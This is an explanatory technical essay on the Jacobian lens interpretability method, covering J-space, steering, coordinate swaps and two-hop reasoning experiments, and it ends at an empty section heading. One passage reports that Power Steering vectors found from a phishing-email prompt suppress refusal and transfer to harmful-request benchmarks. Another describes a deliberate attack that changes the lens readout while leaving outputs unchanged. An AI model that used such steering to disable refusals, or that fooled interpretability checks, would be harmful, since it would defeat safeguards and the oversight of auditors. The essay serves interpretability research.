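The J-lens builds on work by Hernandez and colleagues, who averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples of one relation. Their matrix for "plays the instrument" maps the model's representation of Miles Davis to its representation of a trumpet. The J-lens instead averages over general text and maps to the output vocabulary, so it needs only one matrix per layer for all concepts that have their own token.

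*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a separate "detached" Jacobian for each input by holding some of the model's input-dependent factors fixed while differentiating. Multiplying this Jacobian by the input reproduces the model's output almost exactly. For example, if f(x) = x · x and the first factor is fixed at 3, the detached slope is 3, and 3 × 3 gives the correct output of 9. The ordinary derivative at that point is 6. A detached Jacobian therefore reproduces an output but doesn't measure how that output would respond to steering.

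### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the J-lens vectors usually span the whole space. If researchers can use any number of these vectors, they can write any activation as a combination of them in many different ways, so being made of J-lens vectors would not distinguish one activation from another.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time and only positive amounts. The J-space at a given layer is the set of all points of the form

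c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

for any choice of k J-lens vectors. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and the non-J-space component is whatever remains. Finding the nearest point exactly would mean trying every set of k tokens, so they use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds vectors one by one and readjusts the amounts.

Suppose there are only two J-lens vectors, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the activation is h = (3, 1, 5). With k = 2, the J-space component is (3, 1, 0), which is twice the first vector plus the second. The remainder is (0, 0, 5). The J-space component's squared length is 10, about 29% of the activation's squared length of 35.

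The J-space component explains a much smaller share of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. To choose k, the number of J-lens vectors, the researchers kept adding vectors until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the layers where the lens gives readable results, k was typically about 25. At that k, the J-space component explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

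The choice of k is partly a matter of convenience, and the experiments use 10, 16 or 25 for different purposes. The choice affects what counts as outside the J-space. With k = 1 in the example, the nearest point is (3, 0, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1, 5). The remainder has an inner product of 1 with the second J-lens vector, so adding it would still raise the second token's logit on average. A non-J-space component can therefore have some of the guaranteed effect. If an experiment finds that such a component has only a weak effect, that result depends on the model as well as on the definition.

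### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering along a J-lens vector replaces h with h + αv, as with any other steering vector. Written out, ablation is:

h → h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

For h = (3, 1, 5) and v = (1, 0, 0), ablating v from h gives (0, 1, 5). Because J-lens vectors overlap, ablating one token's vector also changes the scores of tokens the ablation wasn't meant to affect. In this example, the score for the token with vector (1, 1, 0) falls from 4 to 1.

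The coordinate swap exchanges one concept for another, such as "spider" for "ant". Call the source vector v_s and the target vector v_t, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The swap has three steps:

c = V†h
c′ = c with its two entries exchanged
h → h + V(c′ − c)

V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the coefficients for the combination of the two vectors closest to h. The part of h outside their span does not change.

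With v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (1, 1, 0) and h = (3, 1, 5), the coordinates are 2 and 1, since 2v_s + v_t = (3, 1, 0). Swapping them gives v_s + 2v_t = (3, 2, 0). Both vectors have 0 as their third entry, so the 5 in h is unchanged and the patched activation is (3, 2, 5). Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the change, which would give (3, 3, 5).

The swap exchanges amounts but not the tokens' lens scores. In the example, the source token's score, v_s·h, stays at 3 because the added target vector overlaps with the source, while the target's score rises from 4 to 5. The result also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If v_t were (2, 2, 0), which points the same way, the coordinates would be 2 and 0.5, and the swap would produce (4.5, 4, 5). A replication that first rescales every J-lens vector to length 1 is therefore a somewhat different experiment.

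### Which effects come for free

Adding αv at one position, with v = Jᵀw, changes the final-layer vector by about J(αv) on average. The token's score therefore changes by

w·J(αv) = α‖v‖²

This has the same form as the earlier result for the unembedding row at the end of the network. It is positive whenever α is positive and v isn't zero, and no other direction of the same length gives a larger value on average. The earlier result held exactly for any prompt and any α, while this one holds for small changes, averaged over the passages and positions used to compute J.

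Even the average only approximates the model's output, because the calculation leaves out the final rescaling and, on Sonnet 4.5, the last block. A higher logit for "spider" may not make the word more probable if the logit for "spiders" rises more. The average also includes later positions, so a word's vector could make that word more likely twenty tokens later while hardly affecting the next token.

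The swap has a built-in effect too. To first order, and on average, the target token's score gains on the source token's by

(c_s − c_t) ‖v_t − v_s‖²

where c_s and c_t are the two coordinates before the swap. If the activation holds more "soccer" than "rugby", swapping them should favour the word "rugby" over "soccer". When a model has just picked a sport and is about to name it, a successful swap mostly confirms that the approximation still works at the strength used.

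The strength of an intervention limits what the definition guarantees. Yan and colleagues note that the linear approximation becomes exact only as the change shrinks to zero, and that it fails sooner where the function curves more. If a change of size x alters a logit by x − x², a change of 0.1 raises the logit by 0.09, but a change of 2 lowers it by 2. The definition doesn't specify where real interventions fall on such a curve. Many of them alter every token position and a band of layers at once, whereas J describes a change at a single position and layer.

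The average effect also doesn't guarantee the effect on any single prompt. For example, a direction that raises a logit by 3 in two contexts and lowers it by 3 in a third has a mean effect of 1. Its J-lens vector would be labeled as raising the logit, but would lower it in one of the three contexts.

For outputs other than the named token, the definition guarantees no particular direction of change, but it does make a prediction. Adding αv_ant changes the score for "6" by an average of α(v_6·v_ant), to first order. In the legs riddle, where swapping "spider" for "ant" turned the answer from 8 to 6, the built-in push towards "6" over "8" is

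(c_s − c_t) (v_6 − v_8)·(v_ant − v_spider)

Researchers can compute this inner product before they run the experiment. If it is near zero and the answer still changes, the swap has an effect beyond what the inner product measures. If it is large, the "ant" vector may simply contain some of the answer, "6". The inner product is therefore a direct check on whether an intermediate concept's vector contains the answer, but it covers only the average, first-order part of that possibility.

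The definition also doesn't guarantee that the model's activations ever vary along v without intervention. Suppose the second entry of every activation is 0. Networks that compute h₁ and h₁ + 5h₂ would then give identical outputs on all real text, but their Jacobians are (1, 0) and (1, 5). For the second network, the lens would show a strong effect along an axis on which the activations never vary.

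In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They treat the activations a model normally produces as a curved surface inside the full activation space. The model's outputs on normal text determine its behavior on the surface, but not how it responds to a step off it. There is always another smooth function that matches the original everywhere on the surface but has a different mean Jacobian. Behavior on the surface determines the mean Jacobian only in directions that run along the surface at practically every point.

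The theorem doesn't establish that an actual network can reach such a function, so the researchers tried it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a small add-on after layer 16 to change the readout for a sentence about fruit flies and a banana. "Toaster" rose to first place in the lens and "banana" fell to 83rd, while the model's most likely continuation stayed the same and its output probabilities barely moved. The test was a deliberate attack on a single sentence, but it shows that the readout can change a lot in practice while the output barely changes.

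Ordinary networks haven't been through such an attack, and Mackey and colleagues expect training to favour simple functions whose behaviour off the surface is still informative. Their experiments support this. When they kept only the part of each Jacobian that runs along the surface, the averaged lens generally became much worse at finding intermediate concepts. Much of the J-lens's success therefore seems to come from how the model responds to changes that don't normally occur. The lens can still be used as a reading tool, but showing that the model naturally uses what the lens finds requires separate evidence.

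### Amplification without a target word

A Jacobian can also yield steering vectors that aren't tied to a particular word. *Power Steering*, a post from March, finds the directions that the model amplifies most between one layer and a later one. If J now stands for the Jacobian between those two layers on a given prompt, the first vector is the unit vector v that maximises ‖Jv‖, which is the top right singular vector of J. Each later vector maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

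Computing the whole matrix would be expensive, but power iteration, the procedure behind the method's name, avoids it:

1. Start with a random vector v.
2. Compute Jv, the change at the later layer.
3. Compute Jᵀ(Jv), which carries that change back to the earlier layer.
4. Rescale the result to length 1 and return to step 2.

Automatic differentiation computes both products without forming J explicitly. Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's amplification, so the most amplified direction soon dominates. The block version finds several vectors at once by running them in parallel and keeping them orthogonal. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, put the compute required at about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, which is low enough to cover every pair in a model.

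The two contexts from the averaging example show how Power Steering differs from the J-lens. In context A, with J = diag(1, 2), starting at (1, 1) gives (1, 4), (1, 16) and (1, 64) before rescaling, so the rescaled vector converges to (0, 1). Context B gives the same vector, because squaring removes the sign. Power Steering therefore picks the axis that the J-lens average discards. Adding (0, 1) raises the token's logit in A and lowers it in B, so the definition guarantees a large change at the later layer but not what kind. The vector's sign is also arbitrary, since v and −v are amplified equally, and researchers have to try both to see what each does.

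Ayyub and Strand tested Power Steering on Qwen3-14B with seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risks from advanced AI. They compared it with contrastive activation addition and with MELBO, which uses nonlinear optimisation to find a change at an early layer that moves a later layer as much as possible. They scored the vectors by the difference between the logits of the possible answers at the first token, and by having a language model judge full responses. Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than the contrastive vectors, on the evaluation they came from and on others. Power Steering closely matched MELBO on logits and did modestly worse on full responses, with a fraction of the computation per pair of layers.

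The linear and nonlinear searches perform similarly, which suggests that first-order derivatives can be useful well beyond tiny changes, at least for this kind of steering. The transfer between evaluations also goes beyond what the definition guarantees, since the definition refers to neither risk nor any particular answer. A second result calls for more caution. The map of all layer pairs, computed from a single prompt asking for a phishing email, produced vectors that suppress refusal, and these also worked on some categories of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With so many candidates from one prompt, a search is likely to find some that flip the behaviour, so success on the original prompt means little and the evidence comes from the transfer to new requests.

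Steering was easiest on prompts where the model could plausibly do either of two things, such as comply or refuse. A direction that the network strongly amplifies is a reasonable candidate for controlling which behaviour occurs, but amplification alone doesn't show that the direction mediates the behaviour.

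## Why might directions defined by their effect on output match what the model computes with?

A J-lens vector is defined by its effect on a word's logit, and the model may not use it for anything else. Suppose a model's residual stream has two entries, and an early layer writes 1 into both whenever the text is about spiders. The unembedding reads only the first entry to score the word "spider", while a middle layer reads only the second to look up the number of legs. The J-lens vector for "spider" is then (1, 0). Reading along this vector also shows when the second entry is active, because the two entries always rise together. Steering with it makes the model say "spider", but removing it wouldn't affect the leg count.

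Gurnee and colleagues changed the answer to the legs riddle by swapping J-lens vectors, which suggests that in real models, directions defined by their effect on output at least partly overlap with those the model computes with. Explanations for this overlap differ in how much they attribute to the model and how much to the lens.

### Many circuits, one direction

Neel Nanda's explanation, in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, starts with how models recall facts. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model identifies the person at the token "Jordan" and looks up facts about him there, including his connections to basketball and Chicago. The word "sport" comes later, so the model can't yet select the fact it will need, and later positions retrieve the relevant one.

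Many names lead to the concept "basketball", and many later computations can use it, such as naming the sport or predicting that an article will mention a stadium. If 20 circuits write the concept and 30 read it, a separate direction for each pair would require 600 directions, but all the circuits could share one. Nanda compares this to well-organised code, in which different parts communicate through a common interface. A concept that only one circuit writes and only one reads would be an exception, because those two circuits could use a private direction.

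A direction that several circuits share need not affect the output. Nanda connects the two by arguing that some of the circuits that read "basketball" lead the model to output the word. The derivative of the "basketball" logit passes through those circuits and picks up the direction they read, which the other circuits read too. This argument fails in the two-entry model, because the circuit that outputs "spider" and the circuit that counts legs read different entries.

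If Nanda is right, the lens should work better when it includes effects on later tokens, because the model retrieves basketball at "Jordan" but outputs it several tokens later. Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons of lens variants fit this prediction. When they counted only effects at the same position, the lens beat the logit lens only slightly on their quantitative tests. Most of its advantage came from including later positions.

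Nanda also argues that a tiny change in an activation can't set off further look-ups, so the derivative reflects the concept itself and not its associations. That seems only partly right. A tiny change can't switch on a neuron well below its threshold, but it still passes through any look-up that is already active.

On this view, the shared directions form a working memory, and the J-lens approximates it. One source of error is that concepts and tokens don't match one to one. Many models split numbers into digits, so a model that computes 22 on the way to an answer may have a direction for twenty-two but no token for it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "black hole" and "black coffee", which share the token "black". Adding the vectors for the parts doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

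Nanda expects such errors to matter more for steering than for reading, and an example shows why. Let d be the direction the model uses and v a J-lens vector, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. An activation that contains one unit of d scores 0.6 on v, enough to rank the concept high if other concepts score near zero. But ablating v removes only 0.6², or 36%, of the component along d. Removing all of it requires subtracting 1.67 units of v, which also pushes the activation 1.33 units in a direction unrelated to the concept. An ablation can therefore fail because most of the concept remains, and subtracting more of v can succeed because it damages something else.

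### Could training line the two directions up?

In Nanda's second hypothesis, the circuits that write and read a concept have to use the same direction, but almost any direction would work. Each prompt exercises only a few of these circuits and pushes them towards a somewhat arbitrary direction. If those pushes also lean slightly towards the word's output direction, the arbitrary parts cancel over many prompts and the lean towards the output direction accumulates.

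*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result for a much simpler system. If gradient descent minimises exp(−u·w) by adjusting both vectors, u and w become aligned. Each step adds a little of w to u and a little of u to w:

u → u + εw  
w → w + εu

If u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), one large step with ε = 0.5 changes them to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8. Each step lengthens the sum of the two vectors and shortens their difference.

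In a deep network, many layers separate the concept's direction from the unembedding, and the chain rule gives the corresponding push. Suppose "spider" is the correct token at some position, and K is the Jacobian from a middle-layer activation h to the final layer there. Ignoring the final rescaling, training pushes h along

Kᵀ(w − w̄)

where w is the unembedding row for "spider" and w̄ is the average of all rows, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the context-specific parts of K cancel over many prompts, what remains is close to Jᵀ(w − w̄), which is the J-lens vector for "spider" minus a weighted average of the vectors for all tokens. So the pull should be towards the J-lens vector more than towards the unembedding row itself. This is a plausible mechanism and not yet a demonstrated one, because K changes throughout training and "spider" is the correct token only in some contexts.

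The evidence counts against the simplest version, in which a concept's direction is its word's unembedding row. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ordered the directions of the residual stream by how much the unembedding rows vary along them. Difference-of-means vectors for word-level concepts lay towards the low-variance end, more so than random directions in 13 of 17 models. Differences between unembedding rows lay towards the high-variance end in the four models where they were tested.

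That result is weaker evidence about the J-lens, which passes each row through a Jacobian, so its vectors can point in a different direction from the rows. Acharya and colleagues also took their concept directions from models reading the words, and a model that has just read "queen" usually has to predict a different word.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute shared directions to the architecture instead. The unembedding and parts of each attention head read the residual stream through linear maps. If such a map can recover a feature in every context, the feature must occupy the same direction, or the same small set of directions, in every context. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe reached only about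 20%. The probe succeeded in exactly those training runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in circles. A linear readout therefore seems to encourage linear structure.

The theorem doesn't explain the match, though, because it gives each linear reader a consistent direction without requiring two readers to share one. The two-entry model therefore satisfies it. A second test by Saurez and colleagues is more relevant. It compared the vectors that attention heads in a Llama model produce for a name, such as "France", with those they produce for descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In four datasets, for between 86% and 98% of heads, a name's vector was more similar to those for descriptions of the same thing than to those for descriptions of other things. This supports the claim that different contexts share directions for a concept, but it doesn't test the link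 to output.

### What averaging selects

Ostrow and colleagues explain the lens without assuming a working memory. They ask which directions survive the averaging, whatever the model uses them for. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from a middle-layer position in context c to the final layer τ tokens later, and let v be a direction of length 1. The derivation measures the effect of v before averaging and after each stage of it:

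1. The magnitude a(v) is the average length of K(c, τ)v over all contexts and lags.
2. Averaging K(c, τ)v over lags gives one vector per context. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the average length of these vectors divided by a(v).
3. Averaging those vectors over contexts gives Jv. The context coherence ρ_c(v) is the length of Jv divided by the average length from step 2.

An average of vectors can't be longer than their average length, so both coherences lie between 0 and 1. In the product of the three factors the intermediate lengths cancel, leaving

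a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v) = ‖Jv‖

The leading singular value of J is the largest value of ‖Jv‖ among directions of length 1. It follows that

σ₁(J) = max a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

Each later singular direction maximises the same product at right angles to the ones before it.

The table gives invented effects of three directions on one output number, over the next two tokens in two contexts.

| Direction | Context A | Context B | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Product |
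|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the document | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of the current word | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Truth of a statement | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The truth direction has the largest effect in each context, but averaging the Jacobian across contexts removes it. The topic direction ranks first because its effect is the same in every context.

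This formula is an identity, so it would hold even for a network with random weights. It describes singular directions, whereas each J-lens vector corresponds to a token. Ostrow and colleagues connect the two by writing each token's vector as a weighted sum of singular directions. Each direction's coefficient is its singular value times the overlap between its effect and the token's unembedding row. J-lens vectors therefore tend to align with directions that have large, steady effects.

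The selected directions can therefore explain any share of the variance in activations. For example, suppose two directions have equally strong effects, but the first's effect is consistent while the second's flips sign between contexts. Averaging keeps only the first. If the variance along the second is 99 times as large, the selected direction explains 1% of the variance. If the proportions are reversed, it explains 99%, with exactly the same Jacobians. The J-space holds at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5, which is compatible with the theory, but almost any other figure would have been too, so a small share isn't evidence that the lens has isolated a small, special workspace.

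The researchers fitted lenses to Wikipedia articles in four open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, then measured the top 50 singular directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three factors fell steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth, and J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. The directions of greatest activation variance were much less orderly, although in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model they matched the J-lens on magnitude after the first five. The test shows that the selection carries over to new kinds of text, but not that the selected directions play a role in reasoning.

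A toy task comes closer to that, because the researchers knew what a good model had to compute. Three hidden variables each moved around a ring of states, and the tokens revealed their values only some of the time, so predicting the next token required keeping track of them. A small transformer learned to do this about as well as the optimal method. When the variables differed in how long their values persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in how fast they moved around the ring, it did so in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

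In a third version, a separate key could flip a variable's visible value, so the variable's effect depended on context. The lens again ranked the variables as predicted, with those flipped most often ranked lower. But the model also needs these variables for its predictions, so a low rank can mean that the model uses a variable differently in different contexts rather than that it hardly uses it.

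The theory weakens some of the evidence for a working memory. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on one subject while doing another task, the subject appeared in the lens. A lens that gives more weight to effects lasting over many tokens would tend to find a subject the model keeps active throughout, whether or not the model has a special store for it. The lens also gives more weight to effects that are consistent across contexts, which explains why it finds concepts that a model can mention in many situations.

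The swap experiments are harder to explain this way. Coherence measures how steadily a direction moves the final-layer vector, and in the two-entry model the first entry does this perfectly but doesn't affect the leg count. So if swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6, the model must be doing something that coherence alone doesn't predict. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether these directions form a global workspace.

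The most coherent directions may encode the kind of document the model is reading rather than what an auditor would call thoughts. In *an exploration of the j lens*, an unfinished study of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the strongest direction at layer 30 moved text between old-fashioned British narration and corporate language. When steered strongly along it, the model solved a multiplication problem correctly, then continued with an old-fashioned exchange about a boy who seemed to be a genius. Steering along the second direction made a tenancy agreement ban pets "no matter how cute they are". Both directions seem to encode document type, which fits the theory's emphasis on steady influences.

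The Gemma study also found that the ranking depends on how the effect is measured. In this model, the rescaling before the unembedding shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others, so the directions that moved the final-layer vector most had little effect on the output. Ostrow and colleagues measure magnitude by the length of the final-layer change, which could rank such directions too high.

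### A few positions carry most of the effect

Yan and colleagues start with a single prompt, where the Jacobian is the best linear description of a small change's effect. They extend this to all prompts by treating the lens as a linear predictor of future final-layer states. This assumes activations are roughly Gaussian.

Ostrow and colleagues correctly object that activations are far from Gaussian, but Yan and colleagues had already derived the resulting error. This error, the gap between the fitted slope and the mean Jacobian, is the average product of two quantities: how far the output is from its mean, and how far the slope of the log-density of activations is from the Gaussian slope. The gap is small if the two quantities are unrelated, so the objection matters to the extent that the few enormous activations occur with unusual outputs.

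The more useful part of their analysis doesn't need the Gaussian assumption. For each pair of positions, they squared the size of the Jacobian from the earlier position to the later one and called this the pair's energy. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of pairs held most of the energy, and that energy became more concentrated in later layers. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself, where the model is computing its next token. Others involved a few positions that influenced much of the later text or drew on much of the earlier text.

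Yan and colleagues then built lenses from selected pairs only. The concept columns give the number of layer-position combinations where the intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens. The next-token column gives the average number of consecutive final layers whose top token is the actual next token.

| Pairs kept | Next token | Concepts, six tasks | Concepts, multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
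| All | 0.94 | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| Top 20% by energy | 1.00 | 22.14 | 16.35 |
| Top 1% by energy | 0.98 | 16.45 | 13.26 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 | 13.28 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 | 16.75 |

Keeping the top fifth improved the average but not the multi-hop score, which comes from questions like the legs riddle. Leaving out same-position effects didn't lower that score, but keeping only those effects did. This fits Nanda's view that the lens finds intermediate concepts through their influence on later tokens. Arithmetic problems showed the reverse. Leaving out same-position effects lowered the count from 12.82 to 6.24, so the explanation may hold better for recalled facts than for other intermediate steps.

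A lens scores higher on these counts when it shows the right concept in more places, but its score doesn't drop when it shows wrong ones. Some of the influential positions may also have little to do with concepts. Ostrow and colleagues skipped the first 16 tokens when fitting their lenses because attention concentrates there regardless of what the text is about.

### Directions that real activations never take

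A derivative depends partly on how a network responds to activations it never produces. Suppose a model's activations always lie on a circle of radius 1, and consider two functions of an activation (x, y):

f(x, y) = x  
g(x, y) = x(2 − x² − y²)

On the circle, x² + y² = 1, so f and g give the same output for every activation that occurs. But the derivative averaged evenly around the circle is (1, 0) for f and (0, 0) for g. A lens would therefore show a clear effect if built from f and none if built from g.

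No direction is tangent to the circle at every point, so Mackey and colleagues' theorem allows the mean derivative to take any value. The natural remedy is to keep only the part of each derivative tangent to the circle, which gives (0.5, 0) for both functions.

For an idealised model, Mackey and colleagues worked out what this tangent-projected lens measures. They assumed that an activation is a sum of concept directions at right angles, each present in a positive amount aᵢ drawn from half of a bell curve with width σᵢ. If f is now the map from a middle-layer activation h to the final layer, the projected lens sends concept i to

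(1/σᵢ²) × average of aᵢ [f(h) − f(h without concept i)]

It compares the final state with and without the concept, giving more weight to cases where the concept is strong. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know than the ordinary J-lens is, because it describes what a concept's presence does in activations that actually occur in the model.

The projected lens was generally much worse than the original at finding intermediate concepts. If it had worked as well, it would have offered a simple explanation for the match.

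One reason is that the parts running along the surface partly cancelled when averaged. They weren't unusually small for individual activations, but they differed more from one another in later layers, where most of the readable results were. The projected lens may therefore have failed because one matrix is a poor summary of a curved surface, not because real variation in activations carries little information. Projecting each activation onto its local surface and then applying the ordinary lens improved readouts from a Qwen model on five of six tasks and left the sixth about the same. In that model, the concepts seem to lie mostly along the surface, even though the matrix that reads them depends on responses away from it.

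Nanda's shared circuits may explain why those responses are informative. If a circuit reads "spider" along a fixed direction, its weights respond to any step along that direction, even one that no text would produce. The derivative can therefore show which direction the circuit reads, but not how often or on which prompts the model writes to that direction.

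## Do Jacobian lens vectors redirect reasoning, or only promote the words they name?

Jacobian lens vectors do promote the words they name. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "soccer" vector for the "rugby" vector at every token position, it answered "Rugby". The definition of a Jacobian lens vector already makes that outcome likely.

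The outcome of a second experiment was less predictable. The researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought, and added the "lightning" vector at every token of the user's message. The model named lightning when it reported what it had detected, but the injection didn't make the word appear earlier in the reply. The timing therefore depended on the context, but the vector still only produced its own word. Evidence about reasoning has to come from swaps that change a word the vectors don't name.

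### Swapping a step the model has to infer

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts whose answer depends on a concept the model must work out. They checked that the lens showed this concept in the middle layers, then used the coordinate swap to replace it with an alternative at every token position. If the model reasons with the concept, its answer should change to the one the alternative implies. In the simplest case, the legs riddle, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

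The rhyming example involves planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. After "fight" was swapped for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change to "morning" is informative because the model wrote that word before the rhyme. If the vector had only made "light" more likely, the line would more naturally have ended in "coming light". But "morning light" is a common phrase, so the "light" vector may also make "morning" slightly more likely on its own.

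In another example, the prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the model answers with the Chinese word for "big". The lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model answers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This is the weakest of the individual cases, because a vector that promotes "long" in English probably promotes its Chinese translation too. Neel Nanda raises this concern in his review of the paper. He adds that English words may rank highest in the lens's list only because their unembedding rows have larger norms, which would make the model look as if it thinks in English more than it does.

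Word promotion explains a fourth case much less well. In this case, the model has to choose between A and B. The prompt gives a history of choices ending in A, says that the last outcome made the model happy or sad, and tells it to consider whether to repeat or switch before replying with one character. Both versions of the prompt mention both strategies, but at the final full stop the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and words like "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these strategy vectors between the versions, the model's answer changed from A to B on the happy prompt and from B to A on the sad one.

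The word "switch" implies the letter B only because the previous choice was A, so some later computation has to combine the word with that choice. Nanda found this example particularly compelling because he saw no good reason for a full stop to hold a strategy if the model were only predicting the next token. The case would be even stronger if "switch" also produced A when the previous choice was B.

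### Fifty two-hop questions

A few successful examples could have been luck, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, which, like the legs riddle, take two steps of recall to answer. For each question, they swapped the true intermediate concept for a random one from the same category. They counted a success only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's most likely next token. The swap succeeded on 54% of the questions for Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

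General damage can't explain these success rates, because disrupting an activation may well remove the right answer but would rarely make one particular wrong answer rank first. The gap between the models is less informative, since it is eight questions out of 50.

Interventions on unspoken intermediates predate the J-lens. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on two-hop questions in two smaller models, LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B. In LLaMA-2, the signal for the intermediate peaked at an earlier layer than the signal for the answer. They edited the activation to make the intermediate's logit-lens score the lowest in the vocabulary while changing other tokens' scores as little as possible. In layers 15 to 20 of both models, this lowered the probability of the right answer, while the same edit applied to random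 tokens had almost no effect.

That experiment removed the intermediate without replacing it, so it couldn't show the model moving to a predicted new answer. The random tokens were also unrelated to the answer, which makes them a poor control for overlap between the intermediate and the answer. The J-lens swaps do test for a predicted new answer, but they have the same problem with overlap.

### Does the vector bring the answer with it?

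The simplest deflationary account is that the "ant" vector contains some "6" and the "spider" vector contains some "8". A small example shows how a swap could then succeed without any reasoning. Suppose an activation has four entries, for spider, ant, eight and six, and the two J-lens vectors are

spider: (1, 0, 0.5, 0)  
ant: (0, 1, 0, 0.5)

At some early layer, h represents the spider but not yet its number of legs, so h = (1, 0, 0, 0). The coordinates are 0.8 for "spider" and 0 for "ant", and swapping them changes h to (0.2, 0.8, −0.4, 0.4). The swap itself adds 0.4 of "six" and subtracts 0.4 of "eight", so the answer could change even if no later layer retrieves how many legs an ant has.

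The other deflationary account is Nanda's, in which the model adds a general "Frenchness" to "is a capital city" and gets Paris without first identifying France. Let the four entries now stand for Frenchness, Chineseness, being a country and being a capital:

France: (1, 0, 1, 0)  
China: (0, 1, 1, 0)  
Paris: (1, 0, 0, 1)  
Beijing: (0, 1, 0, 1)

If h = (1, 0, 0, 0), so that the activation holds only Frenchness, swapping "France" for "China" gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and so does swapping "Paris" for "Beijing". Either swap would lead the model to answer Beijing, although nothing in the computation specifically represents a country.

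To test whether the vector for an intermediate step also carries the answer, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer itself, such as "8" and "6", over different ranges of layers. If the "ant" vector worked only because it carried "6", both kinds of swap should start working at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The researchers conclude that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

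Nanda accepts this as evidence against both deflationary accounts. On the Frenchness account, the two swaps should be about equally effective, as they are in the example above. In the middle layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate was clearly more effective. But in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, he found the two swaps about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at. Frenchness could therefore still explain the results on those prompts, and a median over many prompts can't rule it out for any single one.

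The comparison is weaker evidence against the smuggled answer than against Frenchness, because a coordinate swap only exchanges the amounts already present. In the spider example, the early activation contains neither eight nor six, so swapping "8" for "6" does nothing at that layer, while the animal swap adds 0.4 of six. The answer swap would therefore start working later than the animal swap even if the animal swap acted entirely through the smuggled number. The size of this problem depends on how much of the answer a real model's early activations contain. Adding a fixed amount of "6" at those layers, instead of swapping, would make the comparison fairer.

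### The same swap under different questions

A vector that only promotes one answer should fail when the question changes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about different facts for the same country, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The same swap of the "France" vector for the "China" vector produced China's capital, language and continent, each for the right question.

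The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four members and four functions, or questions about the members, in each category. Each of the 16 functions had 12 ordered pairs of source and replacement, making 192 trials. The swap ranked the correct new answer first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, interprets these results as meaningful evidence that different computations reuse the concept, but not as perfect control over the answer.

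That seems fair, but the successes were very uneven across categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 76 successes came from the 48 country trials. Month trials succeeded partially and animal trials rarely, for a combined 34 successes in 96 trials. Number words never succeeded in 48 trials.

This pattern complicates the reasoning claim because the Frenchness account is also most plausible for countries. A prompt about a capital makes all capitals more likely. If the "China" vector makes everything Chinese more likely, the two effects together make Beijing the top answer without any look-up, and the same applies to languages and continents. The country trials therefore rule out a vector that contains one particular answer, but not a vector that contains many associations, with the prompt determining which one becomes the answer.

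Doubling the strength adds 25 successes, but they are weaker evidence of how the model normally works. If an activation has 2 units of "France" and none of "China", the ordinary swap leaves it with none of "France" and 2 of "China", amounts the model might produce by itself. The doubled swap leaves −2 units of "France" and 4 of "China", and we wouldn't expect an ordinary prompt to produce a negative amount of "France".

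### What predicted failure

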